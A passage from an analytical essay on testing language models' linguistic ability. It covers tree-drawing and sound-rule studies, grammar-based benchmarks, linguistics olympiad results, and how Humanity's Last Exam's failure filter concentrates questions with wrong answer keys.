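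There were exceptions. The difference stayed roughly flat across the Pythia models on several tasks, and the effect of model size was not statistically significant on puzzles where the obvious answer is wrong.

If the same trend holds above 70 billion parameters, misunderstanding the question is a much less plausible explanation for a model's wrong answers now than it was in 2022. When a current model repeatedly gives the wrong answer to a plain question about English, it is more likely to have trouble with the sentence, or to analyse it differently from the answer key.

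Dentella and colleagues anticipated this kind of defence, warning that if people can dismiss any failed test as unsuitable for models, nothing could disprove the claim that models have human-like language. But this defence can itself be tested. It predicts that scores should rise when a tester removes the extra demands, and Hu and Frank show that this can be checked.

However, it can be checked only on models whose probabilities researchers can access. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting outsiders obtain the probabilities of arbitrary words from one of its GPT-3.5 models. With many closed models, researchers can do little more than ask the model directly.

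### Drawing trees and working out sound rules

Analysing sentences takes training that judging them does not. In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) asked models to do the kind of work linguistics students learn to do. They later extended the study to o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1 from September 2024 that writes out reasoning steps before answering. They compared it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

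The test had 90 sentences and 30 sets of invented words, all newly written so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Jason Pohl, in the University of California's announcement of the study, incorrectly describes all 120 items as complex sentences. Three graduate students in linguistics graded the replies, and an answer counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it.

The models had to draw syntactic trees for the sentences, diagrams that show how words group into phrases. "Eliza wanted her cast out" needs two trees because it has two meanings. In one, Eliza wants to be rid of a plaster cast, so "her cast" is a phrase. In the other, she wants somebody expelled, so "cast out" belongs together. All four models said the sentence was ambiguous, but only o1 drew two trees that showed why.

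| Task | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the trees for an ambiguous sentence | 0.63 | 0.33 or less |
| Draw a sentence with phrases nested inside similar phrases | 0.87 | About 0.36 |
| Show where a word has moved from, as "when" does in a question | 0.93 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Say where a sound rule applies | 0.63 | Below 0.14 |

The sound rules came from toy languages of 40 invented words each. In one of them, consonants such as *f* and *s* double between vowels, giving words like "affo" and "amessi". o1 found this rule. GPT-4's answer was that the doubling happens before unstressed vowels, although nothing in the list shows stress. Llama 3.1's answer was that it happens before any vowel, which is wrong because "hao" has a single *h*.

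GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1 were about equally good at naming which sounds change and what they turn into, but the prompt had already listed the sounds to look at. Working out where the change happens took more analysis, and o1 was far better at it than the other two.

Beguš and colleagues made two choices that probably raised the models' scores. They put spaces between the sounds, because a pilot study showed that this helped, and told the models not to draw arrows on the trees, because arrows tended to break the code. A tester who did neither might have mistaken a formatting problem for ignorance of linguistics.

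One part of the test overstated the older models' ability. The models also had to say whether each sentence was ambiguous, or whether it contained nested phrases of the same type, and the right answer was always yes. A model that always said yes would get full marks, and the PNAS exchange had shown that some earlier models had a strong tendency to say yes. On the nesting question, the three older models scored 100% while o1 wrongly said no three times, but this is hardly evidence that the older models were better at spotting nesting.

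The results for trees of ambiguous sentences are also less certain than they look in the table. The task had only 30 sentences, and no two models differed significantly on it after Beguš and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. o1's lead on the other three tasks was much clearer.

### Like a human expert?

In October 2025, Quanta Magazine covered the study in *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human*, a headline that compared o1 to a human expert. o1 found where the sound rule applied in 19 of the 30 toy languages, but no linguist or student took the test, so there is no human score to compare with that result.

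The study is stronger evidence against claims that models cannot do this work at all. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". David Mortensen, a computational linguist at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved in the study, told Quanta Magazine that the results appear to invalidate the view that language models are "not really doing language". However, o1 applied a theory it could have learned from textbooks, and Quanta reported that no model had yet come up with an original idea about language or taught linguists anything new.

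Another linguist, Roni Katzir, argued in 2023 that extra time and resources did not help ChatGPT. Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1 did better than GPT-4 because it reasons before answering. This is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways too, and the study did not test o1 with its reasoning switched off.

o1-preview is now more than two years old, so its errors are a poor guide to what current models get wrong. They do help to make sense of the linguist whom Palazzolo interviewed. Someone who wrote ten sound puzzles a week like these would have found three or four that o1-preview failed, which is about how many tasks a week he was finding for its successor, o3. The match is loose, since he was testing a stronger model and was trying to write difficult tasks.

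### Giving the model the grammar book

A linguist studying an unfamiliar language can normally consult a reference grammar, which prints example sentences with a gloss (a line labelling each part of each word), an English translation and an explanation of the rule. *LINGGYM* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turned this material into a test. It took 19,612 examples from grammars of 18 little-studied languages, removed a word from each, and asked models to pick the missing word from four options. It also varied how much of the surrounding material the models could see.

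Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 41% on questions about morphology, the structure of words, when given only the sentence. Adding the gloss raised its score to 44%, and adding the grammar's explanation raised it to 62%. It reached 77% with the English translation as well.

The model's error rate fell by more than a third once it had the gloss and the explanation, both of which a human linguist would expect to have, so much of the apparent gap was due to missing information. A tester who stopped at 41% might have concluded instead that the model was bad at the morphology of rare languages.

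The last jump, from 62% to 77%, is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues could not always remove the meaning of the missing word from the translation, and even when they did, the English could reveal the answer. In one question about Palula, a language of northern Pakistan, the translation mentions five or some other number of feet of snow. The options are "six", "fifty-six" and two forms of the word for "people", so anyone can answer without knowing any Palula grammar.

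Results for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, support the same conclusion. Across all the questions, it scored 44% with the sentence alone and 59% with the gloss and explanation, but 69% with just the sentence and its translation. Some of the improvement in these tests therefore comes from common sense about English.

The lowest scores may also overstate the models' ability. Guessing would give 25%, and every model scored higher even when given only a sentence in a language that few people speak. Yang and colleagues suspect contamination, because the grammars are freely available online.

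DeepSeek-R1 32B, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the best overall, with 81% when it had all the material. Its remaining errors have several causes:

- Some of the glosses are full of abbreviations that the prompt never explained. In Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, the model left off an ending that means "with", apparently because it could not interpret the label. Yang and colleagues say that future prompts should explain these abbreviations.
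- Some questions may not have had a single right answer. In Ulwa, also from Papua New Guinea, the model chose "maweka" for "also" when the key had "moweka", but Yang and colleagues themselves say that the two forms have the same meaning.
- Other errors look more like a lack of ability. In a Moloko sentence about three goats "that you gave to me", the model picked the verb form that means "give to you". The translation made clear who received the goats.

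Their results also make it less clear that o1 did well because it reasons. Asking models to think step by step brought no clear improvement. DeepSeek-R1 32B, which had been trained to reason at length, came first, but a smaller DeepSeek model with similar training did poorly. OpenAI's o4-mini, another reasoning model, did no better than several models without such training. Yang and colleagues could not afford to test the largest models of the time, so 81% does not establish the limit of what AI could do, even in 2025.

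### Rare grammar in invented languages

Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, avoided the problem of published grammars by inventing the test languages. They gave models English sentences and asked them to rearrange the words and add grammatical labels according to a set of rules. If the rules put the verb first, "the cat caught the fish" should become "caught the cat the fish".

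The two researchers used 45 sentences and nine sets of rules. Eight sets were loosely based on real languages, including Turkish, Welsh and Vietnamese, and the ninth was a deliberately difficult combination of features that almost never occur together. One of the researchers, a trained linguist, wrote all 405 correct answers.

Taguchi and Sproat first put all the rules for a language into a single prompt, and the models struggled. For the main experiments, they had the models apply one rule at a time instead. The single-prompt method would have tested how well a model handles a long prompt as much as how well it understands grammar.

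Even with the rules split up, some models did much better than others, and models handled common grammatical patterns better than rare ones. English puts the subject first, then the verb, then the object. Moving the verb to the end is in principle no easier than swapping the subject and the object, but far more of the world's languages have the first order than the second. The instructions contain everything a model needs for either change, so missing information cannot explain why it would do worse on the rarer one. More likely, the models rely partly on having seen similar patterns in training.

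The evidence has some weaknesses. The difficult ninth language combines rare word order with complicated word endings, so there are more places to go wrong. The scoring is also based on the number of changes needed to correct an answer, so some serious mistakes count as small ones. Turning "the cat caught the fat rat" into "the fat rat caught the cat" reverses the meaning, but takes only two changes to correct.

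Still, rare combinations of rules are a promising place for an expert to look for failures. The linguist in Dzieza's article complained that whichever obscure language he chose, the model would find the right papers. A newly invented language would avoid this problem because there would be no papers about it. Taguchi and Sproat have put their sentences and answers online, so anyone can test a newer model on them, though a new set of rules would be safer now that the answers are public.

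## Models at the International Linguistics Olympiad

Linguistics olympiads are contests in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a small sample of it. *The Linguistics Olympiads* (2026) traces them to a contest that Alfred Zhurinski started in the Soviet Union in 1965. The largest, the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), began in 2003 and drew 255 contestants from 46 countries in 2026. Each problem contains everything a solver needs, as in Taguchi and Sproat's tests with invented languages. The languages are real, but the organisers choose obscure ones that contestants are unlikely to have encountered.

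In 2025, the linguist in Palazzolo's article was finding GPT-5 harder to stump, but a more powerful version of that model got 90 out of 98 olympiad items wrong. A year later, the olympiad's jury gave a different model a gold-medal score. Models improved in between, but the two tests differed in too many other ways to show by how much.

### A small puzzle

A very easy puzzle in the olympiad style might give these five sentences to someone who knows no Turkish:

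| Turkish | English |
|---|---|
| Çay şekersiz | The tea has no sugar |
| Çorba tuzsuz | The soup has no salt |
| Kahve sütsüz | The coffee has no milk |
| Adam parasız | The man has no money |
| Yol sonsuz | The road has no end |

The task is to translate "The tree has no roots", given *ağaç* for "tree" and *kök* for "root".

The second word of every sentence ends in *s*, a vowel and *z*, so this ending probably means "without". Removing it leaves *şeker*, *tuz*, *süt*, *para* and *son*, which must mean "sugar", "salt", "milk", "money" and "end". The vowel in the ending depends on the last vowel of the noun. It is *i* after *e*, *ı* (an *i* without a dot) after *a*, *u* after *u* or *o*, and *ü* after *ü*.

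None of the five nouns contains *ö*, so the solver has to extend the rule. Since *o* takes the same ending as *u*, the solver can reasonably guess that *ö* takes the same ending as *ü*. That gives *Ağaç köksüz*, which is correct.

Real IOL problems take much longer. Contestants get six hours for five of them, and they have to write out the rules they found as well as the answers. Some problems pair each sentence with its translation, as here, while others give them in jumbled order for contestants to match up.

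### Tests on past problems

Early results were poor. The best model tested on *Linguini*, a 2024 benchmark of 894 questions from 160 IOL problems, got 24% of them right. In January 2025, Goyal and Dan reported in *IOLBENCH* that even the most advanced models struggled significantly. Later that year, Majmudar and Filatova found in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* that models did better than people on most types of puzzle. The exceptions were puzzles about writing systems and about understudied languages.

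*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) contains the fullest results from 2025. Kocmi and colleagues gave 20 models the problems from the 2024 IOL, translated into 15 languages, and scored the answers out of 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the models with an average of 36.3 points, compared with 79 for the human winner that year. Kocmi and colleagues thought Gemini's score would barely have earned a bronze medal.

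Kocmi and colleagues also found that a model's score can vary with the language of its instructions. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 24.6 points with instructions in English, its lowest score among the 15 languages, and 33.8 with instructions in German or Spanish. They could not explain the difference and suspect that repeated runs in one language might vary just as much.

### GPT-5 Pro gets eight items right

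Yong Zheng-Xin, a computer science PhD student at Brown University, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro soon after the July 2025 olympiad. *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* (2025) reports the model's results on two parts of the Team Contest, which was a problem about Camling, a language of Nepal. Both parts were matching exercises, so Yong could score them by comparing letters with the official answers. When the prompt forbade web search, GPT-5 Pro got eight of the 98 items right, five in the first part and three in the second. Yong concluded that the model had no chance of a gold medal and that its skill in mathematics did not carry over to linguistics.

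Eight out of 98 is a very low score, but several features of the test could have lowered it. One was that Yong gave the model screenshots, because copying the text garbled the Camling letters. To check that the model could work from screenshots, Yong also gave it six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it solved three and part of a fourth. This check was sensible but not conclusive. A model that misreads an English word in a maths problem can usually guess the right one, but it can't do this in Camling, where one wrong letter can hide a word ending.

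In matching exercises, one mistake can also cause many others, because a wrong pairing uses up a translation that belongs to another sentence and suggests false rules for the rest. Garnham and Shareghi, in *Could language models win the International Linguistics Olympiad?*, found that matching was the hardest format for two of the three models they tested. GPT-5 Pro's 90 wrong answers could therefore come from a few early errors. But its eight right answers are not much better than chance. If someone pairs *n* sentences with *n* translations at random, each pairing has a 1 in *n* chance of being right, so on average one is right however long the list is. If each part was one long list, guessing would have produced about two right answers.

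Yong typed the prompts into ChatGPT by hand and reports only one set of answers produced without web access, so readers cannot tell which items the model always fails and which it failed only once. The Team Contest is also designed for four students working together. Individual medals depend on the five individual problems, which Yong did not use, so the score is weak evidence of what medal the model would have won.

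GPT-5 Pro did very well with web access, but the official solutions were already online. In the first part it found tables of Camling grammar, and in the second it reported that it had checked its answers against the official solutions. Yong rightly treated this as a test of search rather than of reasoning.

### A gold-medal score on secret problems

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) used the five individual problems from the 2026 IOL. The olympiad's organisers kept these secret until the contest, so no model could have learned the solutions in training.

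Members of the IOL jury marked the work of five AI systems with the same marking schemes they had used for the students. At least two jurors marked each problem and settled disagreements by discussion. They knew the answers came from AI systems, but not which system had written each one.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 out of 100, which would have placed it fourth among the 255 contestants. The lowest gold medallist scored 70. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, just above the silver threshold of 58.4. Opus did best on kinship terms in Sakurabiat, a language of Brazil, where it got 19 marks out of 20. It did worst on colour words in Yélî Dnye, from an island in Papua New Guinea, where it got 10.5.

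The jury marked only one set of answers from Opus, but a lucky run is unlikely to explain the result. That set scored 61.0 on an automatic measure before any tidying of its format, and Opus averaged 60.1 on the same measure over three repeated runs.

Opus might still have known something about the languages. One of them, Komnzo, had appeared in the 2024 IOL, whose solutions are public. Sánchez and colleagues therefore quizzed nine models on facts and words from the five languages. Opus got 69% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 83%, although Opus was much better at the olympiad problems. When the researchers removed the language names and background information from the problems, Opus's average score fell only from 60.1 to 57.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores fell clearly only for Yélî Dnye, whose name reveals an answer because *dnye* means "language".

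Opus 4.8 may not have been the best model for the task. Sánchez and colleagues left out Anthropic's Fable 5 because using it required data retention.

### Why 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare

| | Yong | Kocmi and colleagues | Sánchez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top model | GPT-5 Pro (the only one) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Problems | Part of the 2025 Team Contest | 2024 individual problems | 2026 individual problems |
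| Input | Screenshots in a chat window | Text | Text |
| Marking | Matching letters | Automatic, with partial credit for translations | Jury, with marks for explanations |
| Solutions online | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | 8 of 98 | 36.3 of 100 | 79.5 of 100 |

Yong and the 2026 jury used different models, problems, input formats and marking, so the difference between 8% and almost 80% in the last row isn't a reliable measure of a year's progress. Running GPT-5 Pro on the 2026 problems would have helped to separate the effects of these differences, but Sánchez and colleagues did not include it.

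A better comparison is between the English results of Kocmi and colleagues and the 2026 automatic scores, before any answers were tidied. Google's score rose from 38 to 50, OpenAI's from 21 to 52, Anthropic's from 25 to 61 and DeepSeek's from 23 to 37. The problems and scoring formulas differ, and some of the earlier models were not their makers' strongest. Even so, rises this large at all four companies are hard to explain without real progress.

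*Linguini* seems to show much less of it, but its old and new scores count different things. When Sánchez and colleagues ran the benchmark on current models, the best exact-match score was 34%, only ten points above the 2024 record of 24.05%. That record is the share of questions answered correctly, 215 out of 894. Every new exact-match score is a multiple of 1/160, and *Linguini* has 160 problems, so the new scores apparently follow a much stricter rule, counting a problem as right only if all its answers are right. A problem has between five and six questions on average, so a model that got each question right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about 29% of such problems.

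### Doubling a small model's score

Sánchez and colleagues also ran an open contest for small models. Each entry had 30 minutes on one modest graphics processor, with no internet access. The organisers' best example entry used a compressed version of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and scored 9.4 out of 100 on the automatic measure. The winning team scored 19.8 with the same model.

The top teams had changed how they ran the model. They switched off the repetition penalty, a default setting that makes a model less likely to produce the same characters again. Repeated characters are common in these languages, so the penalty pushed the model away from correct answers. Most of the top teams also sampled extra answers and replaced the first one only if several of the new ones agreed. They put a lot of work into extracting a clean answer from the model's output.

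To measure the effect of each technique, Sánchez and colleagues compared runs by the same team with and without it:

| Technique | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Voting among several answers | +2.1 |
| Retrying or reformatting answers | +1.4 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (asking for written reasoning before the answer) | −1.6 |
| Asking for answers in JSON, a structured data format | −4.7 |

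Chain-of-thought prompting lowered scores because the reasoning used up the 30 minutes and made the answer harder to extract. This may partly explain the low score of the organisers' entry, which used it. Reasoning can help a lot when there is enough time. In the tests without a time limit, a larger Qwen model scored 26.7 with its reasoning mode on and 19.4 with it off.

Some of the winner's lead was luck. The fifth-placed team submitted a script that differed from the winner's only in blank spaces, and it scored 16.7. That is still seven points above the organisers' entry, so most of the winner's improvement over that entry was real.

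Large models also lost marks over formatting. The automatic scorer matched answers to the key by position, so one missing line could make it mark every later answer wrong. After Sánchez and colleagues wrote software to repair such errors, Opus's score on the olympiad problems rose from 61.0 to 75.1, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 52.2. The repair widened Opus's lead from 9 points to 23, although the content of both models' answers was unchanged.

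### What the jury noticed

| System | Automatic score | Jury score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.4 | 60.5 |
| Best answers from four mid-sized open models | 33.5 | 20.3 |
| Winner of the small-model contest | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| Entry ranked 11th in that contest | 14.6 | 2.5 |

The jury ranked the five systems in the same order as the automatic scores did, but the systems were so far apart that almost any sensible measure would have done the same. Compared with the jury's marks, automatic scoring overrated the three weaker systems by about 13 points and underrated the two strongest by about four. By the jury's marks, the small model that had doubled its score would still have placed in the bottom 5% of contestants.

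One reason is that the automatic score gives credit for wrong answers that resemble right ones. It is the geometric mean of the percentage of exact matches and chrF, which measures how many short character strings two answers share. The contest winner had 12.4% exact matches and a chrF of 31.6, which gives √(12.4 × 31.6) = 19.8.

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what chrF can reward. In Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua unrelated to the Ulwa of Papua New Guinea, "iguana" is *kahma* and "your iguana", said to several people, is *kahmanama*. The possessive *-mana-* goes inside the noun. Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, answered *kahmana*, which matches the first seven of the nine letters, but both the form and the position of the possessive are wrong.

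The other reason is that the jury gave marks for explanations, which the automatic scorer ignored. Strong models gained from this and weak ones lost. The small-model winner's explanations included nonsense, and some weaker systems invented words that were not in the data. In *LOBSTER*, Lian, Huang and colleagues had already proposed assessing more than final answers, using past IOL problems with written step-by-step solutions.

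Jurors also saw models contradict themselves, which a scoring method that only matched answers would have missed. In several answers about Yélî Dnye, Gemini wrongly explained the names of objects as doubled forms of colour words. When a later question asked directly how colour words are formed, it correctly answered that some come from doubling and others from comparisons.

The models' explanations were inconsistent partly because of how the test was set up, so the results don't show that models cannot build one consistent analysis. A student writes a single explanation for the whole problem, but Sánchez and colleagues asked the models for a separate one with each question. They could have tested for this ability by asking for all the answers and one set of rules together.

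In the Komnzo problem, no model identified the element *-a-* that appears in sentences about the less recent past, an error that is harder to blame on the prompt. Students sometimes find broad patterns of this sort. This is only one example, and Opus still scored 16 out of 20 on the problem. Students and models mostly had trouble with the same rules (the correlation in difficulty was 0.57).

### Disguising the language

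A model may already know the language in a problem even if the problem has been kept secret. To address this, Khouja and colleagues took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, removed the names of the languages, and swapped letters to make up to six disguised versions of each.

The swaps have to preserve the pattern the solver is looking for. In Turkish, *e* and *i* take the same ending, as do *o* and *u*, *ö* and *ü*, and *a* and *ı*. A disguise can replace one of these pairs with another, but splitting a pair could make the puzzle unsolvable. Two IOL medallists checked a sample of the disguised problems and found they could still solve them by the same steps.

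In the March 2026 version of the paper, the best models score about 59% on the original problems, and none scores above 48% on the disguised ones. GPT-5 has the top score, which falls to 31% on the hardest level, and to 29% overall if each question counts only in the disguised version on which the model does worst.

Some of the difference clearly comes from recall. Khouja and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, problems with the essential information removed. It still got 8% right in the original spelling and 2% when the spelling was disguised. In one case it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, a language it had already learned. Disguising the spelling also tended to lower models' scores more in widely spoken languages such as Japanese and Finnish. Scores fell by a similar amount on five UK problems that had not yet appeared online, so the models were not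 just recalling published solutions.

But the disguise may also make problems harder for reasons unrelated to recall. In a trial with 172 people on six fairly easy problems, those who got a disguised version scored 5.7 points lower. On the same problems, models scored 8.6 points lower on average, but those trained to reason scored only 5.8 points lower, about the same drop as for people. So, at least on easy problems, a drop in a reasoning model's score is weak evidence that it relied on memory.

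Better elicitation also raises scores on the disguised puzzles. Garnham and Shareghi had models work out the rules before applying them, repeated this up to 32 times, and took the most common answer. For matching problems they used a step-by-step version of the same method. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 23.4% to 36.5%. Models gave the right answer at least once in 32 attempts far more often than they gave it as their most common answer, though some questions had so few options that models could have guessed it. Garnham and Shareghi still considered linguistic puzzles an unsolved challenge, because scores remained well below those on comparable mathematics tests.

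They avoided help that does part of the contestant's work. They cite the example of *UNVEILING* (2025), in which people first split the words into their meaningful parts. Scores rose, but finding those parts is much of what an olympiad problem tests.

The *LingOly-TOO* results also make Yong's result look less representative. GPT-5 got 48% of the disguised questions right with text input, and 31% at the hardest level, while the more powerful GPT-5 Pro got 8% of the Camling items right from screenshots. The UK problems are easier than the international ones, which could account for some of the difference. The paper has no scores for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 48% reflects 2025 models and is weak evidence of how the medal-level models of 2026 would do on disguised questions.

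## Humanity's Last Exam, built from questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam invited experts in every academic subject to submit questions, and accepted only those that a group of leading models had just got wrong. Linguistics olympiad problems, by contrast, are written for school students, and researchers gave them to models afterwards.

The exam came out in January 2025 and quickly became a standard measure of progress in AI. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) described it as designed to test the limits of what AI systems "cannot do". By November 2026, a model could answer almost three quarters of its questions correctly.

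### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, ran the project. They and the contributors described the finished exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Nature, 2026). Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries wrote the questions. Most of the writers were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees.

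The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper. A question that the models could answer earned nothing, as in the paid projects that Mercor runs.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Attempts by contributors to stump the models | More than 70,000 |
| Questions that stumped the models | About 13,000 |
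| Candidates after the first round of expert review | 6,000 |
| Public exam | 2,500 |

The organisers also keep a private set, to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public questions.

The failure filter ran automatically before a contributor could submit a question. It tested each question on GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no images. About three quarters of the final questions require a short exact answer, and every model had to get those wrong. The rest are multiple-choice questions with at least five options, which could still pass if one model answered correctly, since it might have guessed.

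Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded the questions in their own fields and suggested improvements. Each question got one to three reviews before the organisers and reviewers chose the final set. The reviewers did not have to confirm that the answers were right. Their instructions allowed three to five minutes per question and did not require a full check of the question writer's reasoning (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*, preprint of the Nature paper).

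One published example, from linguistics, gives a verse of the Psalms in Hebrew and asks for every syllable that ends in a consonant. Scholars disagree about how medieval readers pronounced the text, so the question names four researchers whose reconstruction the answer should follow. Without those names, a model could give a defensible answer and still be marked wrong.

The exam had 3,000 questions at its launch, and the organisers later removed some. They looked for questions that a model could answer only with a web search, and dropped those whose answers were easy to find. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, notes that questions from a backup pool replaced some of those removed.

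### Why the first scores were so low

Scale AI announced at the launch that current models could answer fewer than 10% of the questions. o1 scored 8.0%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and GPT-4o 2.7%. The organisers acknowledge in the Nature paper that these scores were low "partially by design".

All four models had been used to filter the questions, as in the tests that Bowman criticised, and they scored above zero mainly because their answers vary from run to run. o1's 8% therefore mostly measures how often it got a question right after getting it wrong the first time. The organisers warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

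The questions were also hard for models that weren't used to filter them. DeepSeek R1, which was not part of the filter, scored 8.5% on the questions without images. If contributors had mostly found quirks of the filter models, or questions those models missed by chance, R1 should have done much better. Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released several months after the exam, scored 7.8%.

But contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models and succeeded in only about 13,000, so at least one model gave an acceptable answer in roughly four attempts out of five. Some attempts were probably new versions of a question that had already failed to stump the models, so this is not the share of distinct questions. A reader who saw only the 8% would not know that the models had answered most of what the experts tried.

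The organisers, Phan and colleagues, thought it plausible that models would go from 8% to over 50% by the end of 2025.

### How a failure filter collects wrong answers

The filter rejects a question when a model's answer matches the expert's. This often happens when the question is good and the expert's answer is right, but rarely when the expert's answer is wrong, so the filter removes many sound questions and hardly any faulty ones.

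Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, that 50 have a wrong answer key, and that the models can answer 90% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 855 sound questions and leaves 95. All 50 faulty questions remain, so they make up 34% of the 145 that are left.

In general, if *f* is the share of submissions with a wrong key and *a* is the share of sound questions that the models answer, then

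faulty share after the filter = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*))

With *f* fixed at 5%, better models make the problem much worse:

| Sound questions the models answer | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 97% | 28.5 | 50 | 64% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

The experts in this example are equally careful in every row, but at 97%, most of the models' apparent failures are the experts' own errors.

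The real exam's pass rate falls between those in the second and third rows. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key, those 3,500 would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true error rate among the attempts.

The calculation assumes that a model never matches a wrong answer key, but sometimes one will, either by luck on a multiple-choice question or by making the same mistake as the expert. If this removed one in ten faulty questions, the share in the 90% row would fall only from 34% to 32%. Ambiguous questions are more likely to be removed than those with a plainly wrong key, since some models may interpret them as the author did.

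The number of models in the filter also affects which questions remain. Because an exact-answer question was kept only if every model failed it, *a* is the share of sound questions that at least one model can answer, which is higher than any single model's score. This rule is good at removing questions that one model missed by chance, but it also makes wrong answer keys a larger share of what is left. A filter that needs only one of three models to fail, like the one for Mercor's circuit designers, keeps more questions that a model missed by chance, but wrong answer keys make up a smaller share of them.

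The second assumption is that nobody checks the questions afterwards. Very good review can repair the damage. In the 90% row, if reviewers caught half of the faulty questions and kept all the sound ones, 25 of the remaining 120 questions, or 21%, would still be faulty. Reviewers would have to catch 90% of the faulty questions to get back to the original 5%, and 97% of them in the 97% row. The filter has removed a fraction *a* of the sound questions, so reviewers must remove the same fraction of the faulty ones to restore the original proportions.

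Reviewers with three to five minutes per question are unlikely to manage that. They and the organisers rejected most of the 13,000 questions, but this lowers the share of faulty questions only if they rejected faulty questions at a higher rate than sound ones. They mainly judged whether a question was clear, closed-ended and difficult, and a question with a wrong answer key can meet all three criteria.

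### Checking the answer keys

The organisers ran two audits of their own before the release. They recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and passed any disagreement back and forth among the students, the question's author and themselves until everyone agreed. After the first audit they removed or revised questions with problems like those it had found, then audited a new sample. The Nature paper gives the size of each sample as 200, while the preprint gives 300. They finally estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the official answers in the public exam. If this figure comes from a single sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

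In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, published a much higher figure for chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse used one of its agents and independent experts to check the 321 questions in these subjects that have no images. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% or so depended on interpretation. FutureHouse's explanation, which the calculation also suggests, was that the organisers had selected questions for stumping models and had not checked the answers thoroughly. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

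The organisers replied by commissioning a new review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%. They argue that the difference from FutureHouse's rate is largely due to method. When they counted a question as faulty if even one reviewer objected, their rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that supported the official answer and that the others had missed. The organisers also say that some outside reviewers misunderstood the multiple-choice questions and looked for proof that the answer was true in general, when such questions can ask for the most plausible of the options given.

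These are reasonable points, and a published paper can be wrong. But the organisers' third argument supports their case less. They say that some answers are hard to check in the literature because they come from contributors' own experiments. Such questions are a fair way to test knowledge that is not on the internet, but another specialist in the same field might not know the answers either, in which case a model's failure would not show a capability gap.

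Even 18% is a high error rate for a test that people use to compare the best models, though the organisers point out that other well-known benchmarks have similar rates of disagreement. The errors mattered little when models scored 8%, because they were failing nearly every question anyway, but they matter a great deal once models score above 70%.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. For questions that seemed faulty but repairable, two separate teams proposed corrections. The result was three groups:

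- 668 questions (27%) were sound as they stood.
- 1,143 (46%) were usable after revision.
- 689 (28%) remained uncertain, because the experts disagreed or lacked the knowledge to decide.

The 73% figure is not the share of wrong answers, because a revision could add a missing condition or fix the notation rather than correct the answer key, and many of the uncertain questions may be fine. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and tended to leave questions in fields with more subjective conventions as uncertain. The uncertain questions probably include much of the linguistics.

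Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version than on the original. On questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, their scores rose by 30 to 40 points. If the whole improvement came from those questions, the flawed questions made up about a quarter of the set, which is near the upper end of the other estimates.

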